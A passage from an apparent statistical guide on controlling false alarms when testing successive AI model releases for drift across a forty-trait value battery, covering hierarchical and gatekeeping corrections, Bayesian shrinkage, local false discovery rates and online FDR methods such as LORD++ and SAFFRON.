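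Nicolai Meinshausen's method, published the same year as Yekutieli's, controls the familywise error rate. Renaux and Bühlmann (2021), in *Efficient Multiple Testing Adjustment for Hierarchical Inference*, describe it as a Bonferroni correction at each level of the hierarchy. The evaluator tests each group at a significance threshold of 5% multiplied by the group's share of all the traits, and tests the smaller groups or traits within it only if the result is significant. With 40 traits, the threshold is 5% for the whole battery, 0.625% for a group of five and 0.125% for a single trait. If the result is significant for a group but not for any of its traits, the evaluator can still report that something in the group has changed.

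| Method | Error rate | Stance flags | Oversight flags | Deference flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BH without groups | FDR over all flags | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Benjamini–Bogomolov | FDR averaged over selected groups | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Yekutieli, 1.25% target | Outer-node FDR | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Meinshausen | Familywise error rate | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Renaux and Bühlmann propose a more powerful version of Meinshausen's method that reuses the error allowance of groups where no drift was found in later tests. In the forty-trait example, it would test each stance trait at 1% and flag four. They present a proof that this keeps the familywise error rate at 5%, but a simple case appears to contradict it. Suppose one stance trait has drifted strongly, the other 39 traits are unchanged, and the tests are independent. Each of the seven unchanged groups has a 0.625% chance of being falsely flagged. If none is, each of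 the four unchanged stance traits has a 1% chance. The total chance of at least one false alarm is about 8%. Meinshausen's original version avoids this problem because it never reuses the allowance of a test that found no drift.

### Whether a tree finds more drift

Tree methods work best when drifted traits cluster in a few groups. In the disease study in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, Yekutieli's method made one finding, while BH on the most specific diagnoses made 20 and a modified BH that accounts for counting only outer nodes made 24. The associations were spread over many branches, and a weak signal at the top of the tree kept Yekutieli's method from testing further down. In simulations where the real effects clustered in one part of the tree, Yekutieli's method found more than the modified BH did.

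Whether to use a tree can matter more than which tree to use. Bichat and colleagues compared two trees for finding gut bacteria that differ between groups of people, one based on evolutionary descent and the other on which bacteria tend to occur together. In simulations where they used the trees to smooth the evidence across related bacteria, the co-occurrence tree did at least as well as the evolutionary one, but plain BH found more than either. On real data, no tree method found significantly more than BH.

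Controlling errors for the units a report will discuss is a stronger reason to use a tree than getting more flags, which isn't enough on its own. An evaluator who plans to report that "oversight has changed" or "political stance has changed" needs an error rate for groups of values.

### Testing the most important traits first

Clinical trials usually rank their outcomes. Researchers use primary outcomes to judge whether a drug works, secondary outcomes to support further claims, and exploratory outcomes to find ideas for later trials. The FDA expects companies to control the chance of any false claim across the primary and secondary outcomes together. Exploratory outcomes need no correction because they generally do not support conclusions. Statisticians have developed several ways to allocate the allowed 5% chance of a false claim in order of importance, and an evaluator can apply these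 methods to traits.

The fixed-sequence method tests traits in a set order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. This controls the familywise error rate because a false flag can occur only if the first unchanged trait in the order tests as significant, which has at most a 5% chance. But one nonsignificant result prevents the method from flagging any later trait. In an FDA example, the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has 0.001, but the company can't claim an effect on the second.

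Suppose the evaluator in the forty-trait example starts with the five oversight traits. One of them has a p-value above 0.30, and the result depends on its place in the order. If it comes last of the five, the method flags the other four, which is more than Holm flags in the whole battery, but if it comes first, the method flags nothing. The evaluator therefore needs a good reason for the order, such as an earlier study that found drift in particular traits.

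Gatekeeping applies the same idea to whole families of tests. Suppose the ten safety-critical traits form the first family and the other thirty form the second. With a Bonferroni correction, each safety trait has a threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005, and only the oversight trait, with a p-value of 0.0024, falls below it.

With a serial gate, the evaluator can go on to the second family only if every test in the first one passes. Some fail here, so the evaluator can't test the other thirty traits. Because all ten tests have to pass, the evaluator may run each at the full 5% level, but even then only four would pass.

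A parallel gate opens when at least one test succeeds, and it transfers only the allowance of the successful tests. Here only the oversight test succeeds, which leaves 0.005 for the other thirty traits. Their Bonferroni threshold is 0.005/30, or about 0.00017. The smallest p-value in the battery is 0.0002, so none of the thirty meets the threshold, and the evaluator flags only oversight. If a second safety trait had succeeded, the threshold would have doubled to about 0.00033, and the strongest stance trait would have been flagged too.

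The nine failed safety tests use up their 4.5%. *An Application of Graphical Approach to Construct Multiple Testing Procedures* gives a similar example with two doses of a drug. The main result for the low dose had a p-value of 0.027, just above its threshold of 0.025, so half of the total allowance was lost and a secondary result for that dose, with a p-value of 0.018, went untested.

### Drawing the plan as a graph

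Graphical methods let an evaluator combine these approaches. Bretz, Posch and colleagues (2011), in *Graphical approaches for multiple comparison procedures*, describe a diagram in which each hypothesis is a point with its own share of the 5%. Arrows show where that share goes if the test succeeds. Let αᵢ be the current allowance for trait i, and gᵢⱼ the fraction that trait i passes to trait j. The procedure is:

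1. Flag any trait i whose p-value is at or below αᵢ. If there is none, stop.
2. Add αᵢgᵢⱼ to the allowance of every remaining trait j.
3. Remove trait i and redirect the arrows that led through it. The new fraction from j to k is (gⱼₖ + gⱼᵢgᵢₖ)/(1 − gⱼᵢgᵢⱼ).
4. Return to the first step.

The allowances can't add up to more than 5%, and the fractions leaving each trait can't add up to more than one. The procedure is a shortcut for closed testing, so it controls the familywise error rate under any dependence between the tests. If several traits qualify at once, the order in which the evaluator flags them doesn't affect the final result.

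Holm's procedure is the graph in which every trait starts with an equal share of the 5% and passes it on in equal parts to the others. In the fixed-sequence method, the first trait starts with the full 5%, and a single chain of arrows leads through the rest.

A graph can also keep the less important traits from depending entirely on the gate. Suppose the evaluator had decided in advance to split 4% among the ten safety traits and 1% among the other thirty. Each safety trait would start with a threshold of 0.004, and each other trait with about 0.00033. The plan would flag the strongest oversight trait and the strongest stance trait. If flagged traits pass their allowance to others in the same family, no further trait qualifies. This plan flags one more trait than the parallel gate, but its safety threshold is slightly stricter.

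### When a gate is worth the price

Testing the safety traits first makes it easier to detect drift in them. In the earlier power example, Bonferroni's power rises from about a third over all forty traits to a half over the ten safety traits. For the other thirty traits, power falls to about 17% if one safety trait is flagged and to zero if none are.

That trade-off makes sense when the decision to release an update depends only on the safety traits, but not when the evaluator also has to report political or social drift. In the first case, the evaluator can still list the p-values for the other traits as exploratory results, without flagging any of those traits. Whether to treat the safety traits as a separate family with its own 5% is a different decision.

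Gatekeeping also suits drift tests less well than drug trials. In a drug trial, further effects are tested only after the drug is shown to work, when the company has a reason to ask what else it does. The evaluator in a drift test goes on to the other thirty traits only if a safety trait appears to have changed. If the safety traits are all stable, the evaluator usually learns nothing about the other traits, although that is when a developer is most likely to release the update.

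An evaluator can reverse the gate by requiring evidence that the safety traits have not moved by more than a set margin. Some drug trials similarly test first that a new drug is not much worse than the old one, and only then whether it is better. Because all ten safety traits would have to pass, each test could use the full 5%, and the other thirty traits would then share a full 5%. But if each stable trait has a 90% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all ten pass only 35% of the time, so this design needs many more questions per safety trait.

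If the aim is only to choose traits for investigation, the evaluator can give important traits more weight without using a gate. *Weighted false discovery rate controlling procedures for clinical trials* describes a version of BH that replaces each test's rank in the threshold with the total weight of the tests up to that rank. With a weight of 2 for each safety trait and 2/3 for each other trait, the method flags the same seven traits as BH in the forty-trait example. The threshold for the second oversight trait rises from 0.00875 to about 0.0092, so its p-value of 0.0085 passes by a wider margin. The guarantee then applies to the weighted share of false flags, in which a false flag on a safety trait counts three times as much as one on any other trait.

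## Shrinking drift estimates with a Bayesian model

The methods so far only decide which traits to flag, whereas a Bayesian model also adjusts the estimated size of each shift. It combines each trait's result with a prior distribution, which describes how large the true shifts are likely to be. This gives a posterior distribution, which describes where the trait's true shift probably lies. In a hierarchical (or multilevel) model, the evaluator estimates the prior from the results for all the traits.

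### How far to shrink an estimate

Let bᵢ be the observed shift on trait i, sᵢ its standard error and βᵢ the true shift. The simplest hierarchical model has two levels:

- bᵢ is βᵢ plus normal noise with standard deviation sᵢ.
- βᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, which all the traits share.

Bayes' theorem multiplies the two normal curves. The product is another normal curve, whose mean is an average of bᵢ and μ, each weighted by one divided by its variance. The posterior for βᵢ therefore has

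mean = wᵢbᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)μ and variance = wᵢsᵢ², where wᵢ = τ²/(τ² + sᵢ²).

The weight wᵢ is small when the standard error is large compared with τ, so noisy estimates move further towards the average. This adjustment is called shrinkage.

Suppose a trait shifts by 9 points with a standard error of 3, and the average true shift is zero.

| Spread of true shifts (τ) | Weight on the data | Estimated shift | 95% interval | Chance that the true shift exceeds 5 points |
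|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.31 | 2.8 | −0.5 to 6.0 | 9% |
| 6 points | 0.80 | 7.2 | 1.9 to 12.5 | 79% |
| Unlimited (no shrinkage) | 1 | 9.0 | 3.1 to 14.9 | 91% |

The other traits determine which row applies. Noise adds to the spread of the observed shifts, so their variance is τ² + s². If forty shifts, each with a standard error of 3, have a variance of 13, subtracting the noise variance of 9 leaves 4, and τ is 2. If their variance is 45, τ is 6.

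Forty traits give only a rough estimate of τ. An observed variance of 13 is compatible with any τ from 0 to about 3.5, which would put the estimate for the 9-point shift anywhere from 0 to 5.2. A fully Bayesian analysis gives τ a prior and averages over its plausible values. The simpler empirical Bayes approach uses only the best estimate of τ. If the observed variance is smaller than the noise variance, that estimate is zero, and the model then assigns probability 1 to all the traits having shifted by the same amount.

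The forty-trait example gives p-values instead of shifts, but they are enough for an approximate version of the model. This version assumes that all the standard errors are equal, the average true shift is zero, and the 28 unlisted p-values are spread evenly between 0.30 and 1. The best estimate of τ is then about 1.2 standard errors, and the weight on the data is 0.59. The 95% intervals exclude zero for traits with p-values below about 0.011. These are the same seven traits that BH flags, although other plausible values of τ would give between three and nine traits.

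### Why flagged drifts look too large

Noise that exaggerates a shift also makes it more likely to pass a significance threshold, so estimates of flagged shifts are too large on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that the relative exaggeration grows as power falls. The table applies the paper's formula to traits with a standard error of 3 points.

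| True shift | Threshold | Power | Average size of a flagged shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.05 | 17% | 7.5 points |
| 3 points | 0.00125 (Bonferroni) | 1.3% | 10.7 points |
| 8.4 points | 0.05 | 80% | 9.5 points |
| 8.4 points | 0.00125 (Bonferroni) | 33% | 11.7 points |

A stricter correction reduces false flags but makes the flagged estimates more exaggerated. When power is very low, a flagged estimate may even have the wrong sign. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Andrew Gelman and John Carlin with 6% power, in which significant estimates were 9.7 times too large on average and 24% had the wrong sign.

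Selecting significant results also affects confidence intervals. van Zwet and Cator showed that when power is 50% or less, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time. For the 3-point shift tested at the 5% threshold, they contain it about 84% of the time.

Shrinkage corrects the exaggeration if the prior is right. Among traits with an observed shift of 9 points, a standard error of 3 and a τ of 2, the average true shift is 2.8 points, the same as the shrunken estimate. Selecting traits by their observed shifts doesn't change this average, because the estimate already takes the observed shift into account. A retest on fresh questions, like the one Kaplan ran, removes the same bias without a prior but requires more data.

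Shrinkage introduces its own bias. If a trait's true shift is 9 points and τ is 2, its shrunken estimate averages only 2.8 points over repeated tests. The estimates are right on average across the traits that share the prior, but not for each trait separately.

### The argument against corrections

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a multilevel model usually makes a separate correction unnecessary. Their argument has two main premises:

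- True effects are almost never exactly zero. Researchers should therefore worry less about false positives and more about getting the sign or size of an effect wrong.
- The effects are similar enough to share a distribution, so each result carries information about the others.

A Bonferroni correction leaves each estimate in place and widens its interval. A multilevel model moves the estimates towards each other. It also narrows their intervals, but by a smaller proportion. When the average is zero, the ratio of an estimate to its standard deviation is multiplied by 1/√(1 + s²/τ²). In the worked case, the ratio of 3 falls to 1.7 if τ is 2 and to 2.7 if τ is 6. The model is therefore stricter when the traits differ less.

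Gelman and colleagues tested this in simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, and the standard errors ranged from 9 to 18. Across all 28 pairs of schools, at least one difference was significant in 47% of the simulations without correction, compared with 5% with the multilevel model. Of the significant differences, 63% had the right sign without correction, compared with 89% with the model. But only 0.5% of comparisons were significant with the model, compared with 7% without correction.

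These simulations drew the true effects from a normal distribution, as the model assumes, so they could not show what happens when the second premise fails. They also compared the model with uncorrected tests, not with Holm or BH.

Gelman and colleagues compared the model with a false discovery rate correction on the average maths scores of US states, where the true differences are large. The model found more differences, but this may be partly because its threshold was looser. They counted a difference when one state had at least a 95% probability of being ahead, which corresponds to a 90% interval that excludes zero.

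The first premise is reasonable for most updates. Training changes a model's weights, so few traits will stay exactly the same, and the evaluator mainly needs to know whether a shift is large enough to matter. The last column of the worked case shows this. The premise fails when an evaluator retests the same weights to check a server, because the true shifts may then all be zero.

The second premise is harder to defend for a value battery, which covers outcomes as different as views on immigration and willingness to be shut down. Gelman and colleagues say that a multilevel model suits several measures of one phenomenon, but that outcomes from "several disparate domains" need more work.

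Researchers sometimes cite this argument when their models don't pool the effects they are testing. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret scientific claims, and cites Gelman to justify skipping a correction. Its model includes random effects for participants and for the conclusions they judged. These shrink the differences between participants and between conclusions, but not the comparisons between groups of readers. An evaluator could make the same mistake with a value battery by pooling the questions within each trait but estimating the forty shifts separately.

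### The chance that one flag is false

The normal model gives no trait any chance of being exactly unchanged. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, describes an alternative that does. A share p₀ of the traits is unchanged and the remaining share p₁ has drifted. Let z be a trait's shift divided by its standard error, f₀(z) the density of z for unchanged traits, and f₁(z) the density for drifted ones. The local false discovery rate is the probability that a trait with a given z is unchanged:

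fdr(z) = p₀f₀(z) / (p₀f₀(z) + p₁f₁(z)).

The ratio f₁(z)/f₀(z) is a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the result is if the trait has drifted than if it hasn't. The table applies the formula to five traits from the forty-trait example. It assumes that every drifted trait moved by 2.8 standard errors, either up or down, which gives the test 80% power at the 5% threshold.

| Group | p-value | BH-adjusted p-value | Bayes factor | Chance unchanged if 30 of 40 are | Chance unchanged if 36 of 40 are |
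|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and political stance | 0.0002 | 0.008 | 331 | 1% | 3% |
| Oversight acceptance | 0.0024 | 0.024 | 49 | 6% | 16% |
| Oversight acceptance | 0.0085 | 0.049 | 16 | 16% | 36% |
| Oversight acceptance | 0.016 | 0.080 | 8 | 26% | 52% |
| Care for others | 0.048 | 0.160 | 2.5 | 54% | 78% |

The last trait that BH flags at a 5% target has a p-value of 0.0085, and its chance of being unchanged is 16% or 36%, depending on p₀. This chance can exceed 5% because BH's target limits only the average over the whole list. Efron's *Rejoinder* (2008) endorses using the ordinary false discovery rate to choose the list and the local one to show how certain each item is.

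Efron suggests reporting results with a local false discovery rate of 20% or less. If 90% of the traits are unchanged, a trait needs a Bayes factor of at least 36 to qualify, and four traits in the example do. If 75% are unchanged, the threshold falls to 12, and seven traits qualify.

With thousands of tests, an evaluator can estimate most of these quantities from the data. Efron analysed 6,033 genes from a prostate cancer study, of which 17 had a z between 3.1 and 3.3. Unchanged genes alone would have produced about 2.7 in that range, so roughly one in six of the 17 was probably a false alarm. A battery of forty traits gives far too few results for this, so an evaluator has to assume values for p₀ and f₁ or estimate them from earlier releases.

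The prior can also differ between traits. In one of Efron's examples, a result has a local rate of 40% when 90% of the cases are unchanged. If that case had a 50% prior chance of being real, its rate would fall to 6.9%. An evaluator could set a higher prior chance of change for traits that an update was likely to affect, as long as they did so before seeing the results.

### Bayes factors do not correct for multiple tests

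A Bayes factor for one trait is the same whether the evaluator tests that trait alone or along with thirty-nine others. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, explain that any adjustment for the number of tests has to come from the prior probabilities. Giving each trait a fixed 50% prior chance of having drifted provides no adjustment, though it may look neutral. It means expecting about twenty of forty traits to have drifted, or two hundred of four hundred.

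The adjustment appears when the share of drifted traits is unknown and the model learns it from the data. If most traits look stable, the model infers that drift is rare and demands stronger evidence for each one. Suppose every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The prior probability that one particular set of k traits out of m has drifted is then

1 / [(m + 1) × C(m, k)],

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k traits from m. With forty traits, this prior favours "nothing has drifted" over "only this trait has drifted" by 40 to 1. Going from nine drifted traits to ten costs only 3.1 to 1. BH relaxes in much the same way, since it multiplies the smallest p-value by 40 and the tenth smallest by 4.

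Scott and Berger tested ten real effects alongside a growing number of noise variables in one simulated dataset. They counted a variable as found if its posterior probability was at least 50%.

| Noise variables | False findings, fixed 50% prior | False findings, learned prior | Real effects found, fixed 50% prior | Real effects found, learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
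| 40 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

The learned prior prevented false findings but missed more real effects, as any correction does. Scott and Berger also found a flaw in the empirical Bayes version, which plugs in a single best estimate of the share. If "nothing has drifted" fits the data even slightly better than every other possibility, the estimated share is zero, and the model then assigns zero probability to any drift. The fully Bayesian version avoids this by averaging over the possible shares.

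*BayesVarSel* (2016) describes a software package for such analyses. The package offers both the constant prior and Scott and Berger's, so a Bayesian analysis may or may not adjust for the number of tests.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, May 2026) used Bayes factors to address multiple comparisons. Powdthavee asked six language models to judge moral dilemmas, such as paying a bribe, in nine languages, and tested whether the answers differed more between languages whose speakers live under very different institutions. He had preregistered a Westfall–Young correction for the three main hypotheses but used Bayes factors instead, and disclosed the change. He reasoned that using both would be redundant because both methods address multiple comparisons.

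That reason does not hold, because Powdthavee calculated each Bayes factor separately, without a shared model or a learned prior, so the number of tests had no effect on any of them.

The change matters for one of the three hypotheses, which is that institutional differences between languages predict the models' answers better when a dilemma doesn't state the institutional failure. Its p-value was 0.036, which Holm's method raises to 0.108. A Westfall–Young correction might give a lower p-value, but calculating it requires the original data. The Bayes factor of 1.7 was also weak and would raise a 50% prior probability to only 63%. The other two hypotheses were not significant even without correction.

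One secondary result holds up better. Answers varied more between languages on the ambiguous dilemmas than on ordinary personal ones (p = 0.007). The p-value only rises to 0.035 after a Bonferroni correction for five tests (the three main ones and two planned comparisons).

The largest Bayes factor for the link with institutions, 29.6, came from an exploratory analysis that left out Chinese after its results looked anomalous. The standard approximation gives almost exactly this number if the 28 remaining pairs of languages are treated as independent observations, but they are not independent, because each language appears in seven pairs. The permutation test, which allows for this overlap, gave a p-value of 0.033. Powdthavee describes the analysis as hypothesis-generating, which is fair.

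### One large shift among stable traits

A shared prior assumes that the traits are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect a larger shift in one trait than in another. If a single safety-critical trait has changed a lot, the model can shrink the estimate of that change too much.

Suppose one oversight score falls by 12 points with a standard error of 3, while the other 39 shifts vary only as much as chance would produce. The fall has a p-value of 0.00006, so Bonferroni, Holm and BH would all flag it. But the 39 stable traits make τ small, at about 1.8 points, so the model shrinks the fall to 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 6.3. An evaluator who acts only on falls of more than 5 points would probably ignore it.

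Average coverage across the battery can hide this failure. If τ is 2 and one trait has a true shift of 9 points, that trait's 95% interval will contain the true value less than once in a thousand tests. If the intervals for the other 39 traits work as intended, average coverage across all 40 is still about 93%.

One remedy is to shrink each trait's estimate towards the average of its own group instead of the average of the whole battery. If all five oversight traits fall by about 12 points, their group average falls too, and shrinkage hardly changes the estimates. But if only one of the five falls by that much, the group average falls by only 2.4 points, and the model still pulls that trait's estimate most of the way back. Eight groups are also too few to estimate clearly how much groups differ.

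The model can also include other predictors. In a study of a programme for premature infants, Gelman and colleagues let the average effect depend on the child's age and on whether a test was verbal. An evaluator could similarly include a predictor for whether the training data touched on a trait.

Another option is to analyse the ten safety-critical traits on their own. The estimated fall is then 7.2 points, but ten traits are too few to estimate τ precisely, and plausible values of τ give estimates from about 2 to 10 points.

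Under a heavy-tailed prior, most shifts are small but a few can be large. The table compares the normal prior with a simple heavy-tailed one, in which most true shifts have a standard deviation of 1 point and a small share have a standard deviation of 10.

| Observed shift | Normal prior, τ = 1.8 | Heavy-tailed, 5% large shifts | Heavy-tailed, 1% large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
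| 9 points | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 12 points | 3.3 | 10.2 | 7.9 |

The horseshoe prior similarly gives each trait its own spread, multiplied by a spread that all the traits share, so estimates of small shifts shrink almost to zero and estimates of very large ones barely shrink.

The results depend on how common the evaluator expects large shifts to be. One or two large shifts in a battery are hardly enough to tell whether the rate is 1% or 5%, yet assuming 5% instead of 1% more than doubles the estimate for a 9-point shift. Earlier releases give a better estimate of the rate, if there are enough of them. A heavy-tailed prior also barely shrinks large errors, such as those caused by a fault in the scoring model.

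A heavy-tailed prior can still shrink a striking result sharply. Gelman and colleagues discuss a survey in which 52% of very attractive parents' babies were girls, compared with 44% for other parents (p = 0.015). Differences in sex ratio are usually below one percentage point. An analysis with a heavy-tailed prior estimated the difference at well under one point, with only a 58% chance that it was positive.

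An evaluator can't learn from a prior how harmful it would be to miss a loss of oversight. For safety-critical traits, it is better to report the raw shift and its interval beside the shrunken one, and to flag drift using a test whose error rate doesn't depend on the other traits being similar.

### Shrinkage in AI evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has promoted hierarchical statistical models for AI evaluation. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a framework and software for nested results, such as questions within topics within subject areas. They recommend it especially when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points. They also state that it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a single model estimates all the parameters at once. The Institute's *HiBayES* page repeats this claim for comparisons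 of many models or benchmarks.

The model's protection against false alarms comes from the distribution that the shifts share, and the amount of protection depends on that distribution's spread. A single model with forty unrelated shifts and very wide priors would give the same intervals as forty separate tests.

Luettgau and colleagues often use a prior that gives a 95% probability that the spread between subject areas is below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale. In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy is 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning, a gap of about 1.8 on the same scale, but thousands of questions outweighed the prior. With 20 questions per trait, accuracy near 50% and a spread of 0.1, the Bayesian model would shrink a trait's estimate about 95% of the way to the average. An evaluator with little data should therefore check how much the results change under a wider prior.

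The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, where the framework and ordinary t-tests detect the same two differences. The third measures how reasoning effort affects four models on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks, with ten attempts per task. Luettgau and colleagues do not simulate how often the framework detects differences that don't exist, so its error rate for a test of forty traits is unknown.

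They report a difference between two models when the models' 95% intervals don't overlap. For independent estimates with equal standard errors, this is like testing at a significance threshold of about 0.6%, so some of the apparent caution comes from the rule instead of the Bayesian model. They call two results equivalent when one interval lies inside the other. But a very wide interval can contain almost any narrow one, so a trait with too few questions could look stable just because its score is uncertain. Requiring the interval for the drift itself to fall within a preset bound avoids this.

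A strong prior can even decide the result. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compare two simulated models on three tasks, one of which has only 200 questions. Model B is truly 2.5 points better on that task. Resampling the questions does not detect model B's advantage in average accuracy, but a hierarchical model does. The hierarchical model's prior carries as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task and already centres model B 2.5 points above model A. Even if both models had answered the same number of questions correctly, the 95% interval would still have favoured model B.

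*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) provides better evidence that shrinkage helps when labels are scarce. The method starts with a form of prediction-powered inference, Arawjo's remedy for biased AI judges, then shrinks each category's estimate towards a value predicted from the category's characteristics. An extended version also pools results within a hierarchy, such as 34 types of task in five benchmarks.

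Kawano and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark and on real conversations for which they knew every outcome, so they could check the estimates against the true values. Shrinkage made the estimates more accurate, and the 95% intervals contained the true values close to 95% of the time. They also developed a form of cross-validation that helps an evaluator decide whether to shrink the estimates. They warn that a poor model of how categories relate does the most harm in the smallest categories, whose estimates depend most on data from the others.

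The method also requires a random sample. When Kawano and colleagues sampled responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of other responses, the estimates stayed biased no matter how many responses they labelled, and the 95% intervals missed the true values far too often. An evaluator who mainly scores conversations that users complained about would have the same problem, and pooling the traits would not fix it.

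## Testing at every release and searching for new kinds of drift

A developer who releases a new version every month and tests each one for drift on forty traits runs 480 tests a year. If nothing changes all year, testing each trait at the 5% level without correction produces 24 false flags on average.

False alarms accumulate across releases even when each release's tests are corrected for multiple comparisons. When no trait has changed, BH with a 5% target has a 5% chance of raising at least one false flag at each release, and Holm's chance is nearly the same. Over twelve independent releases, the chance of at least one false flag with BH is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

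The false discovery rate (FDR) for the year also exceeds the target when something has changed. Suppose one trait drifts clearly at one release and no other trait changes all year. BH meets its 5% target at every release, but the FDR over the year is more than 25%, because the eleven months without drift add occasional false flags to the single true one. In *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues (2019) simulated 3,000 tests in batches of 10, 100 or 1,000 and found that running BH separately on each batch could push the overall FDR far above its target.

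The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% equally between the releases. Each release gets about 0.42%, and BH would flag nothing in the forty-trait example. An evaluator could instead pool all 480 p-values in December, but that is too late for decisions about a January release. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) points out that rerunning BH on the growing pool every month can also reverse earlier decisions. These remedies all assume that the evaluator wants to control the error rate for the whole year, which is a separate choice.

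### Comparing every release with the same baseline

The 46% figure assumes that test results from different releases are independent, but evaluators often compare every later version with one saved set of answers from the original model. If those answers happened to score low on a trait, every later version will seem to have risen on it.

If the saved scores and the new ones are equally noisy, two such comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. After a false flag at one release, the chance of another on the same trait at the next release is about 18% instead of 5%. Over two releases, the chance of at least one false flag is 9.1%, compared with 9.8% if the comparisons were independent, but the chance of two is about 0.9% instead of 0.25%. An evaluator could mistake the second flag for confirmation of the first.

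Drug trials that compare several treatments with one control group have the same problem. *The use of complex clinical trials*, a review of regulators' positions, explains that sharing a control group lowers the chance of at least one false positive but raises the chance of two or more, without changing the expected number. *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* warns that if the control group's results cause one false finding, they are likely to cause others.

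If an evaluator compares each release with the previous one and uses each set of answers twice, first as the new version and then as the old one, successive comparisons have a correlation of −0.5. A chance rise one month therefore tends to be followed by a chance fall the next. This design can also miss slow drift, since twelve changes of one point may each be too small to detect.

Running the old model again for every comparison removes both links, provided that the questions are also new or that the only noise is randomness in the model's answers. The evaluator can still use the original model as the reference to detect slow drift. If the original model can't be rerun, collecting four times as many baseline answers reduces the correlation from 0.5 to 0.2, again provided that randomness in the answers is the only noise.

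### A budget that discoveries replenish

Online testing methods test each hypothesis as it arrives, and the total number need not be known in advance. They maintain an allowance for error, often called alpha-wealth. Each test uses some of it and each flag restores some, because a longer list of flags can contain more false ones without exceeding the target share of false flags.

LORD is the closest online equivalent of BH. Its improved version, LORD++, starts with a budget w₀ below the target α. It earns α − w₀ for the first flag and α for each later one. The first reward is smaller because one false flag in a list of one is already a false share of 100%. A schedule of fractions γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on, adding up to one, spreads each sum over future tests. If τⱼ is the position of the jth flag, the threshold for test t is

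αₜ = w₀γₜ + (α − w₀)γₜ₋τ₁ + α(γₜ₋τ₂ + γₜ₋τ₃ + …),

counting only flags raised before test t.

Suppose α is 5%, w₀ is 2.5%, and the schedule allots half of each sum to the next test, a quarter to the one after, and so on. The table shows LORD++ applied to the five oversight traits in the forty-trait example, in an order fixed beforehand.

| Test | p-value | Threshold | Flag? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
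| 1 | above 0.30 | 0.0125 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0024 | 0.0063 | Yes | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.0085 | 0.0156 | Yes | 5% |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.0328 | Yes | 5% |
| 5 | 0.0195 | 0.0414 | Yes | 5% |

The thresholds add up to 0.109, so the expected number of false flags is at most 0.109 if the thresholds are treated as fixed. Dividing 0.109 by the four flags gives an estimated false share of 2.7%. LORD++ keeps this estimate at or below 5% after every test.

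The order of the tests matters a great deal. If the evaluator had tested the five harm-refusal traits first, those tests would have used up nearly all the initial budget. The threshold for the strongest oversight trait would then have been at most 0.0004, and LORD++ would have flagged none of the oversight traits. Robertson and colleagues recommend a schedule that declines more slowly, but with the same initial budget, the threshold still falls to about 0.000002 after 480 tests without a flag.

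SAFFRON, an adaptive version of LORD, uses its budget more selectively. *SAFFRON* (2018) compares its relationship to LORD with that of Storey's method to BH. The evaluator chooses a cutoff λ, commonly 0.5, and tests with p-values at or below it use none of the budget. In exchange, the budget and rewards are smaller. In *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018), the starting budget and first reward total (1 − λ)α, and each later flag adds another (1 − λ)α. With λ at 0.5, about half the tests on unchanged traits use none of the budget, which roughly offsets its smaller size. SAFFRON has an advantage over LORD when many traits have drifted, because nearly all the tests on those traits use none of the budget.

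Robertson and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 1,000 independent tests. Dividing a fixed budget without replenishing it always gave less than 20% power. LORD++ did better unless real effects were very rare, but it always had substantially less power than BH. SAFFRON had more power than LORD++ when more than 5% of the tests had a real effect, and more than BH when over half did. Most updates to a model probably change fewer than half of the traits tested, so online testing will usually have less power than BH.

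A battery produces forty p-values at once, so testing them one by one discards information. Zrnic and colleagues developed Batch-BH, which runs BH on each release with a target αₛ that depends on earlier results. Let Rₛ be the number of flags at release s, and Rₛ⁺ the largest number there would be if one of that release's p-values were zero. The evaluator chooses the targets so that the sum over releases of

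αₛ × Rₛ⁺ / (Rₛ⁺ + flags at all other releases)

never exceeds α. Suppose the forty-trait example is the first release and gets a target of 2%. BH flags three stance traits. The remaining 3% allows a target of about 3.2% at the second release, even in the worst case. If that release has no flags and R⁺ is 1, it costs only a quarter of its target, or 0.8%, because of the three earlier flags. About 2.2% is then left for the third.

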